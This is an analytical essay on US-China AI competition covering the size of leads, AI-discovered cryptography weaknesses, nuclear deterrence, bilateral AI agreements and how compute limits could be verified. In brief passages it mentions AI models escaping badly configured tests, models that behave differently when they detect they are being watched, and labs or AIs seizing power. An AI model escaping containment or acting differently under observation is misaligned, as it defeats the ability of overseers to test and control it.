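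Belief in a decisive advantage can affect policy even if the belief is wrong. RAND ran exercises in which players advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

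### How large the lead is now

Nobody outside the labs can measure the gap that matters most, between the best unreleased American and Chinese models. As a proxy, analysts take open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, and measure how much earlier a closed model reached the same score.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates how far open-weight models are behind using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI uses its own index of general capabilities and has made a separate estimate for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

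| Source | What it compares with the best closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | China's Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general capabilities | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
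| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

All of these gaps are small compared with the 20 to 30 years between the two sides' weapons in the Gulf War, and they change quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the gap at nearly ten months when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and at roughly two to three and a half months by mid-2026. The 17-benchmark comparison found its smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, only a month after V3. The methods differ, but one good release seems able to remove most of a lead.

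Results on private tests suggest that the shorter estimates overrate open models. Developers can tune a model for public questions, or the questions can end up in its training data by accident. The real American lead might also be longer because American labs test models they haven't released, although Chinese labs may be doing the same.

### How a lead could grow or disappear

A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI took over AI research. Suppose the leading lab is three months ahead when its models begin to make research ten times faster. When its rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader is ahead by what would have been 30 months of work at the old pace. But the rival's research now runs ten times faster too, so it will match the leader's present models in another three months, and the lead in calendar time is unchanged.

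Whether a three-month lead is enough depends on what the leader wants to do. It is most dangerous when the leader can use it without manufacturing anything. If those three months are worth thirty months of progress, the leader might be able to break into most of its rival's computers, and a software attack can take effect at once. But a country still has to build its ships and missiles, and if both sides build equally fast, the one that starts three months earlier will finish only three months earlier.

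The lead grows in calendar time only if the rival works more slowly, which a shortage of computing power could cause. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance (the power of the linked chips that train and run AI) in May 2025, and China had 15%. With five times the computing power, the United States could run about five times as many automated researchers. They wouldn't make progress five times as fast, because many would repeat one another's work or wait for the same experiment to finish.

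If research speed rose with the square root of computing power, the American side would be about 2.2 times as fast. China would need two years to make the progress the Americans made in 11 months, and would fall a further 13 months behind. Controls on chip exports are meant to have this effect. Segal thinks that if development keeps requiring so much computing power and AI begins to improve itself, countries such as India and Japan will never catch up.

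The calculation probably overstates the American advantage, since several competing labs share those chips and use many of them to serve customers. The Chinese government could devote much of its smaller supply to one project.

Copying can shrink a lead. A rival can train its model on the leader's answers, hire the leader's engineers or steal the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to keep a determined state from stealing model weights. But a stolen model only matches what the leader had on the day of the theft. If the leader is progressing ten times faster than before, a model stolen three months ago is behind by what used to be 30 months of progress. The thief also needs enough chips to make use of the model.

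AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither the US nor China is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony, because that would require a breakthrough its owner could defend. The argument is strong if the lead depends on one secret method, since rivals could steal or rediscover it. It is weaker if the lead comes from owning most of the chips, because rivals can't copy hardware as easily as a method.

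More modestly, Anthropic hopes that export controls and measures against copying will give democracies a "commanding lead" by 2028 and avoid a neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party. Such a lead could be worth having even if it never let anyone dominate the world.

### How AI becomes power

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, identifies five ways AGI could change the power of the United States or China. It concludes that dominance would not follow automatically, because a country would have to find uses for AGI that were valuable enough to justify their cost, and it might fail to do so.

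Economic growth and productive capacity come closest to being decisive on their own. Situational Awareness suggests that growth could reach tens of percent a year. If a country with a quarter of the world's output, roughly the American share, grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would out-produce the rest of the world combined in just under five years. The effect is much smaller in a RAND growth model, where embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. With that advantage, the same country would need about 30 years, which would give other countries plenty of time to adopt the technology.

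*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers a more extreme possibility, in which growth keeps speeding up. With steady growth, a country that is one year behind stays behind by the same percentage. But if each doubling of output takes half as long as the last, the follower falls further behind. If the first doubling takes four years, a follower that takes the same path a year later has half the leader's output seven years after the leader starts, and about a fifth nine months after that. Shortages of land, materials or electricity would eventually end this acceleration. The post also sets aside the chance that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

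AGI could also bring influence over the information people receive around the world. If people in a hundred countries used American AI models to answer their questions, American companies would have some control over what those people learned about Taiwan. But governments can block foreign services, as China does, so this influence would mostly be limited to countries that allowed those services.

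CNAS's next mechanism is new military capabilities, whose value depends on cost as well as quality. An AI-designed interceptor that never misses is still a bad bargain if it costs ten times as much as the drone it shoots down and the enemy has thousands of drones.

The last two mechanisms can easily reduce the leader's power. The first is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, which could leave the leader weaker than a rival that had never built AGI. The second is the political effects of all the other mechanisms. If a fifth of the leading country's workers lost their jobs in three years, its government might be too busy at home to dominate other countries. Frightened neighbors might also ally against it, as Napoleon's enemies did.

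Jim Mitre's Foreign Affairs essay *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (December 2026) examines America's struggle to turn its technological breakthroughs into a real lead. The United States was struggling even though its labs already had the best models, so better AI does not become power by itself. Some of the difficulty comes from slow diffusion, which a country can speed up, so America's struggle doesn't prove that turning AI into power will always be hard.

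### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

A country with the world's largest economy and best army would still have to fear its rival's nuclear weapons. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that military AGI would not protect its owner from these weapons as long as they are easier to hide than to find, they are easier to launch than to stop, and a single successful attack can do intolerable damage. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to end the first two conditions, and he mentions "impenetrable missile defense" among its possible products.

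Submarines are hard to find mainly because seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, so navies listen for them, and a modern missile submarine makes little more noise than the sea around it. AI can pick out a faint signal that a human operator would miss and combine sound with magnetic readings or small disturbances on the surface, but it can't recover a signal that no sensor recorded. A superintelligence would probably have to design better sensors, and then people or machines would have to spread them across whole oceans.

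Missiles on trucks are easier to see but hard to hit. AI can search satellite images for them in minutes. But in the 30 minutes a missile might take to arrive, a truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour could move anywhere within an area of about 1,250 square kilometers. The attacker has to track each truck continuously, including through forests and tunnels, and tell it apart from decoys.

An attacker also has to destroy nearly all of the launchers. The table assumes that the victim has 100 launchers with one missile each, and that each attempt to destroy one succeeds or fails independently.

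| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of intercepting each missile that survives | Chance that nothing gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | No defense | 0.6% |
| 99% | No defense | 37% |
| 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% |

Finding launchers and shooting down missiles work much better together than either does alone, so Aschenbrenner is right to consider both. But even with the capabilities in the last row, which far exceed those of any military today, a president who ordered the attack would accept a one in ten chance of losing a city. If the target country built 200 more launchers, the chance of stopping every missile would fall from 90% to 74%.

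Real failures are also correlated. One decoy that fooled every sensor could let dozens of missiles through. Nobody can rehearse the whole attack, so the president would have to rely on the AI's own estimate of the attack's chances of success, which again raises the question of whether to trust it.

The rival would react too. It could use AI to design better decoys and quieter submarines. It could also keep its missiles ready to fire at the first warning, or let local commanders launch them if they lost contact with the capital. Those last two steps would make an accidental nuclear war more likely even if AI never became good enough to disarm anyone.

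Nuclear weapons protect their owners better than they protect anyone else. *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (Acton and Panda, 2026) argues that the power of the American arsenal will probably erode whatever happens, especially the credibility of American promises to defend allies. A country with far better AI might therefore be unable to threaten a nuclear power's survival but still be able to coerce states without nuclear weapons, though perhaps not into giving it everything it wanted. The Perry World House paper adds that AGI would leave in place, and might worsen, other limits on turning military strength into political results. For example, the United States had vastly better weapons than the Taliban but still left Afghanistan after 20 years.

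### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

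The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics and were chosen to resist future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Three days before the companies' statement, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies said that recent AI advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, also takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is near.

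The findings are evidence against long exclusive leads, because two competitors found weaknesses within months of each other. Codebreakers used to keep such secrets much longer. IBM and the NSA knew of a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, by the mid-1970s, but academic researchers didn't publish it until around 1990. The two companies don't seem to expect a lead that long. They point out in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

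But Anthropic and OpenAI have models of similar strength, so the coincidence is weak evidence about how soon a Chinese lab could do the same. If the gaps measured for open-weight models are a fair guide, a Chinese lab might have an equally capable model within a year.

The government also had trouble warning people without giving clues to rivals. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators of sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. By the next day, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of methods, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his reasoning. Neither company has confirmed his conclusion. Even if Valsorda is wrong about the details, foreign labs now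 know that there is something to find, and learning that is often a large part of the work of finding it.

A spy agency that alone could break common encryption would have a great advantage. Washington gave up some of that advantage by urging everyone to switch to stronger encryption, since foreign governments can take the same advice. But it may have kept some. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and American agencies can presumably do the same.

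The case is encouraging for defenders, but their timing was lucky. They had a replacement ready because they had spent years preparing for quantum computers. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at attacking cryptography, because the world was already switching to new methods and could still test them (quoted in Willison 2026).

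That same month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. No working system depended on HAWK, so Anthropic could publish the attack. If AI had broken the new official standards, defenders would have had to switch to slower or less tested methods.

Defenders also need much more time to switch than the models took to find the weakness. If a hostile lab finds the same weakness in mid-2027, a bank that finishes switching at the end of 2029 will have been exposed for two and a half years, and switching won't protect messages that the lab's government has already recorded. A state with such a discovery could steal secrets and disrupt companies on a large scale, but it still couldn't conquer a nuclear power with it. Even a very large lead of this kind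 would therefore fall well short of decisive.

### Whether the power would belong to states or labs

Private companies made the cryptography discoveries and reported them, and the government needs private companies for the defense as well. The firms that backed the switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) include Anthropic, OpenAI, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The last four run much of the software and computing that everyone else depends on.

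This fits Segal's argument that the frontier labs are geopolitical actors in their own right. The US government funded much of the early research in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. In AI, American private investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the government spent roughly $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The labs also understand their models better than any regulator, so a breakthrough could take the government by surprise. Segal thinks technology companies could set standards before governments do, and could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. He adds that a lab that built superintelligence might have the means to seize power itself.

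Segal's main example of the unsettled balance is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to give the world's strongest military everything it wanted, and the Pentagon punished the company by declaring it a supply chain risk. At the time, the military was still using Anthropic's Claude to support its operations in Iran.

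The labs are not equal to states, although the dispute makes them look indispensable. For now, they have the knowledge but no army or territory, and they need chips, electricity and the protection of the courts. The US government can interfere with all three, and Anthropic and OpenAI did take their findings to Washington first.

If a superintelligence gave anyone decisive power, the few hundred people at a company who could use the model would have that power before their government did. A president would have to learn that the model existed, understand what it could do, and then get the company's cooperation or take control. Each step would take time, and the lead might last only a few months. Governments could shorten the delay by putting officials inside the labs beforehand, but this would also make it easier for a president to misuse the model.

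### What a decisive lead would look like

A decisive lead would probably leave signs before anyone used it, though some would be visible only to the labs and intelligence agencies.

| What to watch | A decisive lead may be forming | It probably isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between labs | Rivals can't repeat the leader's results after a year or more, even knowing that they are possible | Several labs make the same discoveries within months |
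| Speed of research | One lab's progress speeds up sharply and its rivals' doesn't | All the leading labs speed up at about the same time |
| Economy | One country grows by 10% a year or more while similar economies don't | Growth rises modestly in many countries |
| Weapons | One country puts new kinds of weapons into service in months and in large numbers | New designs still take years to reach the armed forces |
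| Nuclear forces | One country can track nearly all of its rival's submarines and mobile missiles and shoot down most survivors | Submarines stay hidden, and decoys improve as fast as sensors |

The cryptography findings are a fairly clean test of the first row. If researchers in China or at a university find the same weaknesses by the summer of 2027, the American lead on this problem was short, and if nobody does for three years, it was longer than the published gaps suggest. The test is imperfect because a Chinese lab that found them might also keep quiet.

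A rival's behavior is a less reliable sign. If China suddenly built hundreds of new missile launchers, it might have learned that American AI could find its old ones, or it might only fear that the AI would soon be able to.

A navy can test whether AI could find a rival's submarines by using its best AI to hunt its own. If it found them all, it would have good reason to think it could find a rival's too, and it could keep the exercise secret from foreign governments. But to use this ability, the country would still have to spread sensors through the oceans and build thousands of interceptors. That would probably take years, and its rivals would see much of it.

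## Whether the United States and China are racing, and whether they can agree on limits

Fear of a rival's decisive lead is a reason to hurry only if the rival might build superintelligence first. American officials say that the United States and China are in a race, but they rarely say what would count as winning. The two countries compete to sell AI and to use it in their factories and armed forces, but there is much less evidence that China's government is trying to build superintelligence first.

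### What each country is trying to do

The American pursuit of superintelligence is easy to document, at least among companies. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was turning its attention beyond AGI to superintelligence, and Meta named a new division Superintelligence Labs that summer. Investors have funded these ambitions. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at roughly 23 times China's. That comparison leaves out Chinese state money, but even if including it quadrupled the Chinese total, American private investment would still be nearly six times as large.

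China's government also wants to lead the world in AI. A 2017 plan called for China to be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. But the government's recent targets are mostly about using AI. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, to steer AI firmly toward applications. The "AI Plus" plan, released that August, calls for AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets without building anything close to superintelligence.

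Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his goal was AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu has announced a path to superintelligence. The Chinese government's view is less clear, partly because the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo used this term when it told officials to take the technology seriously. It could have meant either AGI or general-purpose AI.

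China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmarks by about 15% early in 2026 and by about 3% in October. This doesn't settle whether the two countries are racing toward superintelligence, because a lab that only wanted to sell a better office assistant would have closed the gap in much the same way.

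Beijing's handling of American chips is more informative. By May 2026 Washington had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but Nvidia had not yet delivered any, according to Fudan University's analysis. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing had slowed earlier purchases while officials argued over whether the purchases would deepen China's dependence on American technology. In November Treasury Secretary Bessent still described "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

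If Beijing had expected superintelligence within two years, and expected it to decide who dominated the world, it would probably have taken the chips and worried about dependence later. It did have other reasons to hesitate. The American terms included a share of the revenue and a stop in the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Still, Beijing appears to be preparing more for a contest lasting decades than for a short race.

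China also presents itself as an organizer of cooperation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether the talks with Washington were a sufficient framework for governing AI, a foreign ministry spokesman answered that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes the proposed organization as a way for Beijing to write the rules and acquire technology while delaying the leader in AI. There is also a simpler commercial motive, since Chinese companies give away strong open-weight models and rules that favor sharing would help them find users. Beijing could have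 either motive whether or not it also wanted superintelligence.

### How talk of a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned about this situation in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They thought a real race would be dangerous and winning one might be too, but also that the language of racing could do harm before any race existed. It makes cooperation look naive and safety look like a delay. It also leads the other country to believe that somebody intends to dominate it, so that country invests more. Hawks in the first country can then cite this investment as evidence of a race, which they had previously lacked.

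In the two-state game, words alone could change whether a government races. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. If speeches about dominance lower its estimate of that likelihood from 50% to 30%, racing becomes the better choice, even though neither country has built anything new.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence did not support the claim that China was racing the United States to superintelligence, and that a country acting on the claim could make it true.

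The best-known precedent is the missile gap. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American officials and journalists predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The gap Americans had feared appeared after they had armed against it, although Soviet leaders also had other reasons to build, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis.

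The usual reply is that preparing for a real rival is prudent. Before spy satellites, Americans couldn't count Soviet missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev was boasting that his factories turned them out like sausages. Wrongly ignoring him would have been much worse than overspending. The atomic bomb is an even better example. The Allied scientists who feared a German bomb were racing against a program that never became a full-scale effort, but in 1942 nobody could safely have assumed that.

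This is a good argument for taking precautions while the facts are unknown, but a poor one for continuing regardless once they are known. Both the Minuteman program and the Manhattan Project continued after the fears that had prompted them were gone. The argument also doesn't justify every kind of precaution. Guarding model weights and watching Chinese data centers would protect the United States if China were racing, and would give China little reason to start if it weren't. A speech promising dominance would alarm China in either case without protecting the United States.

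Recent events suggest that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh may have overestimated the importance of rhetoric. Lee reports that Beijing first dismissed Anthropic's Mythos model, released to a limited group in 2026, as American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. It later feared that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. The model's abilities apparently changed Beijing's view. If so, quieter American rhetoric would help only a little while American labs kept releasing such models. But the same fear also gave China a reason to talk to the United States.

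### From Lima to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Agreement was easy because neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and neither had to give up any weapons. According to an analysis from Fudan University, a second round of the Geneva talks never reached the agenda after Trump took office in 2025.

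Trump revived the subject when he visited Beijing in May 2026. The two leaders agreed to start government talks on AI, and Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Bessent, who led the American side, described a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. The topic was a shrewd choice because it required neither government to limit itself. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) also quotes Bessent as saying that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and reports that he thought the lead was why Beijing wanted to talk at all.

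Xi's return visit to Washington, from September 23 to 25, produced the first standing arrangements. The two sides set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

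Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, however, kept "AI". The difference is harmless while the two governments only talk, but in a treaty limiting "SI", it could lead them to disagree about whether they had restricted a few future systems or every program that makes predictions.

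The leaders also spoke about different things. Xi told Trump that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that people must keep control of AI, according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same source reports that in a speech on November 10, Bessent hoped the next meeting would lead to exchanges on how to test advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command".

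Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements.

The Chinese account is more general. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, which the state news agency Xinhua published on the day of the meeting, Yang and Wang (2026) write that Xi called for better communication to prevent AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. They mention no agreement on military decisions. They use the Chinese term for "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's remarks and the Chinese term for "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's.

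The two accounts don't contradict each other. Official summaries are short, so Xi may have accepted the military point without Xinhua reporting it. But if Beijing later denies making such a commitment, Washington will have only Bessent's interview as evidence.

### What the agreements require

None of these agreements is a treaty, so none is legally binding, and the published accounts set no penalty for breaking them.

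| Meeting | What the governments announced | What they left undefined | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | How far AI may advise the person who decides | Almost nothing |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Government talks on AI | The agenda, and what "guardrails" would be | Whether the talks take place |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and what a warning must say | Very little, since the messages are private |
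| Shenzhen, November 2026 | United States: humans involved in military decisions. China: AI under human control | What "involved" means, and which decisions count | Almost nothing |

Bessent first described the Shenzhen agreement as covering "any military decisions", but then spoke of "major military actions" and of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. An air defense system that shoots down drones on its own would violate the broader version but might comply with the narrower one. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

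Even the broad version would allow an AI system to make nearly all the decisions, as long as a human was involved in each one. If the system proposed 100 targets an hour and an officer had to approve every target, the officer would have 36 seconds for each, which is rarely enough to find a mistake.

The incident channel could help a government tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Suppose an American model escapes from a badly configured test, as Claude models did in 2026, and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers trace the attack to American computers, but without a warning, their government has to guess whether Washington ordered it. A prompt message that names the model and offers help in stopping it could prevent a dangerous mistake.

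Getting a government to send that message is the hard part, because it would be admitting a failure to its main rival and possibly revealing what its best models can do. Bessent has said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents with its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

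A government might also refuse a call. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused.

Specialists who follow the talks have modest hopes for them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by China Daily, would begin with "selective sharing" about incidents that are already public and expand it over time. He also thinks the dialogue's official status matters because it brings Beijing's support and a signal from the top that talks can begin. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect that they are being watched, and on how to build sandboxes that can contain them. Engineers in both countries need answers to these questions, and sharing them would not require either government to slow down.

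### What checking a limit on training would take

An actual limit on AI would need inspection, and the easiest thing to inspect is computing power. The amount of computation in a training run is roughly

number of chips × useful speed of each chip × time

An agreement between the United States and China might prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's 2023 order made companies report to the government. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI training in 2023 and 2024, does at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers usually get about 40% of that. At that rate, a developer would reach the limit in about 29 days with 100,000 of these chips, or about 290 days with 10,000.

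The inspectors would have to do three things, the first of which is to count each country's chips. The United States could once estimate China's supply largely from Nvidia's sales, but Chinese companies now make many of their own chips, which made up more than 41% of shipments in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. Inspectors would therefore need access to chip factories in both countries' supply chains. Their count would also have to be very accurate. If a country had two million chips and hid 2% of them, those 40,000 chips could complete the forbidden run in about 72 days.

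Next, the two countries would have to find the chips. A site with 100,000 chips uses about 140 megawatts including cooling, as much as about 100,000 American homes. Satellites can see the building, the power lines and the heat. A site with 10,000 chips uses about 14 megawatts, as many ordinary factories do. So a cheater could probably hide a small site but not a very large one, and would have to train its models slowly.

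The hardest task is learning what the chips are being used for. Inspectors can't be allowed to read a company's files, because they might copy the model. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way around this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on, without revealing anything about the model itself. The developer would later give a record of the training to a facility that both sides trusted. Inspectors there would repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the training and check the results against the fingerprints.

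Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If 5% of the declared chips were doing forbidden work, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 1% were, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. But random checks work only on chips that the inspectors know about.

Some limits would be difficult to check even with full access. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts. Most of that work is the model writing answers, so from outside it looks much like serving customers. A limit on computing power would also weaken as methods improved. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a training run of 10²⁶ operations could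 achieve what would have taken eight times as many at the start, so the two governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

Counting chips and inspecting data centers could therefore verify a cap on the size of the largest training runs fairly well, if both countries let inspectors in, including at military sites. These methods could not show how capable a model was or stop a small team from discovering a better technique. They would not help with the Shenzhen agreement, because an army could keep a human in its targeting system during inspections and remove the human afterwards with a software update.

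### Whether China would cheat

Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg, a physicist and chip entrepreneur, think China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because it is behind and gains if everyone else slows down. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet violations during the Cold War.

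They also consider verification nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or run a phishing campaign, and an inspector would have nothing to count. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny its adversaries chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent, relying on advantages they expect to last five to ten years.

The strongest argument against an agreement is the difference between the two political systems. An American engineer who saw her company break a treaty could go to a newspaper or a court, while a Chinese engineer who did the same would risk prison. An agreement that relied on each country to police itself would therefore favor China. Physical inspection doesn't depend on Chinese law, so this difference is a reason to require inspection rather than to reject every agreement.

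Cheating also matters less when the other side can detect it in time. In 1983, American satellites spotted a Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet government eventually admitted that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, and tore it down before it ever worked. The Soviet biological weapons program, by contrast, went undetected for years under a treaty with no inspections. For AI, inspectors would have to find a hidden site of 10,000 chips within the 290 days it would need to finish a forbidden training run. Nobody knows whether they could, because no government has tried.

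The claim that China gains from limits because it is behind is true only if China cheats. A freeze that both sides observe preserves the leader's advantage, so countries that are behind usually dislike freezes. China refused to join the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and tested its first bomb the following year. Its interest in AI limits therefore needs explaining. Dodge and Hochberg attribute it to a plan to cheat, but Lee's account of Chinese fears about American hacking tools explains it at least as well.

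Their own policy also depends on the kind of monitoring they say can't be done. They write that computing time, model weights, engineering talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet they want strict controls on the chips sent to China, including those already there. If the United States can't keep track of chips, it can't keep them from China either. They report that current controls leak badly. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They could answer that a leaky ban still slows China, whereas a leaky treaty would slow only the United States. That is a fair distinction, but better tracking of chips would be worth having under either policy.

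James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, takes a more moderate position. Asked at a Brookings discussion in October whether AI was ready for arms control, he replied, "The short answer is no," according to China Daily. The two governments see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He would start with standards, principles and guidelines. His objection is about timing, so the technical exchanges that Sheehan wants could gradually resolve it.

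### Proposals to slow down at home

Some people in the industry want their own government to act without waiting for a treaty. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter asked more for the means to slow down than for a slowdown, which makes it similar to RAND's advice to develop verification technology now.

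Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with the support of Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

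The waiting period is the most original part, because it applies to the point at which AI research might begin to accelerate itself. It gives people time to study a model before that model influences its successor. How much it slows a lab depends on how often the lab reaches that point. A lab that built two much stronger models a year would spend 120 to 180 days a year waiting. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones, so that much waiting could in theory erase the American lead within a year.

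If a leading American lab waited months before using a new model in its own research, its lead over Chinese developers probably wouldn't shrink very fast. The lab could still sell the new model in the meantime, and its researchers could keep using the old one. Chinese developers also learn partly from American models, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. But if a Chinese lab automated its own research, it could use those months to get ahead.

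David Sacks, who left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that an established company was asking for rules that would protect it from competition. The charge is partly fair for the testing and risk assessments, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small one. Congress could reduce that disadvantage by exempting companies that train only smaller models. The charge applies much less to the waiting period, which would restrain whichever lab had the strongest model, often Anthropic itself, and give its competitors up to three months to catch up.

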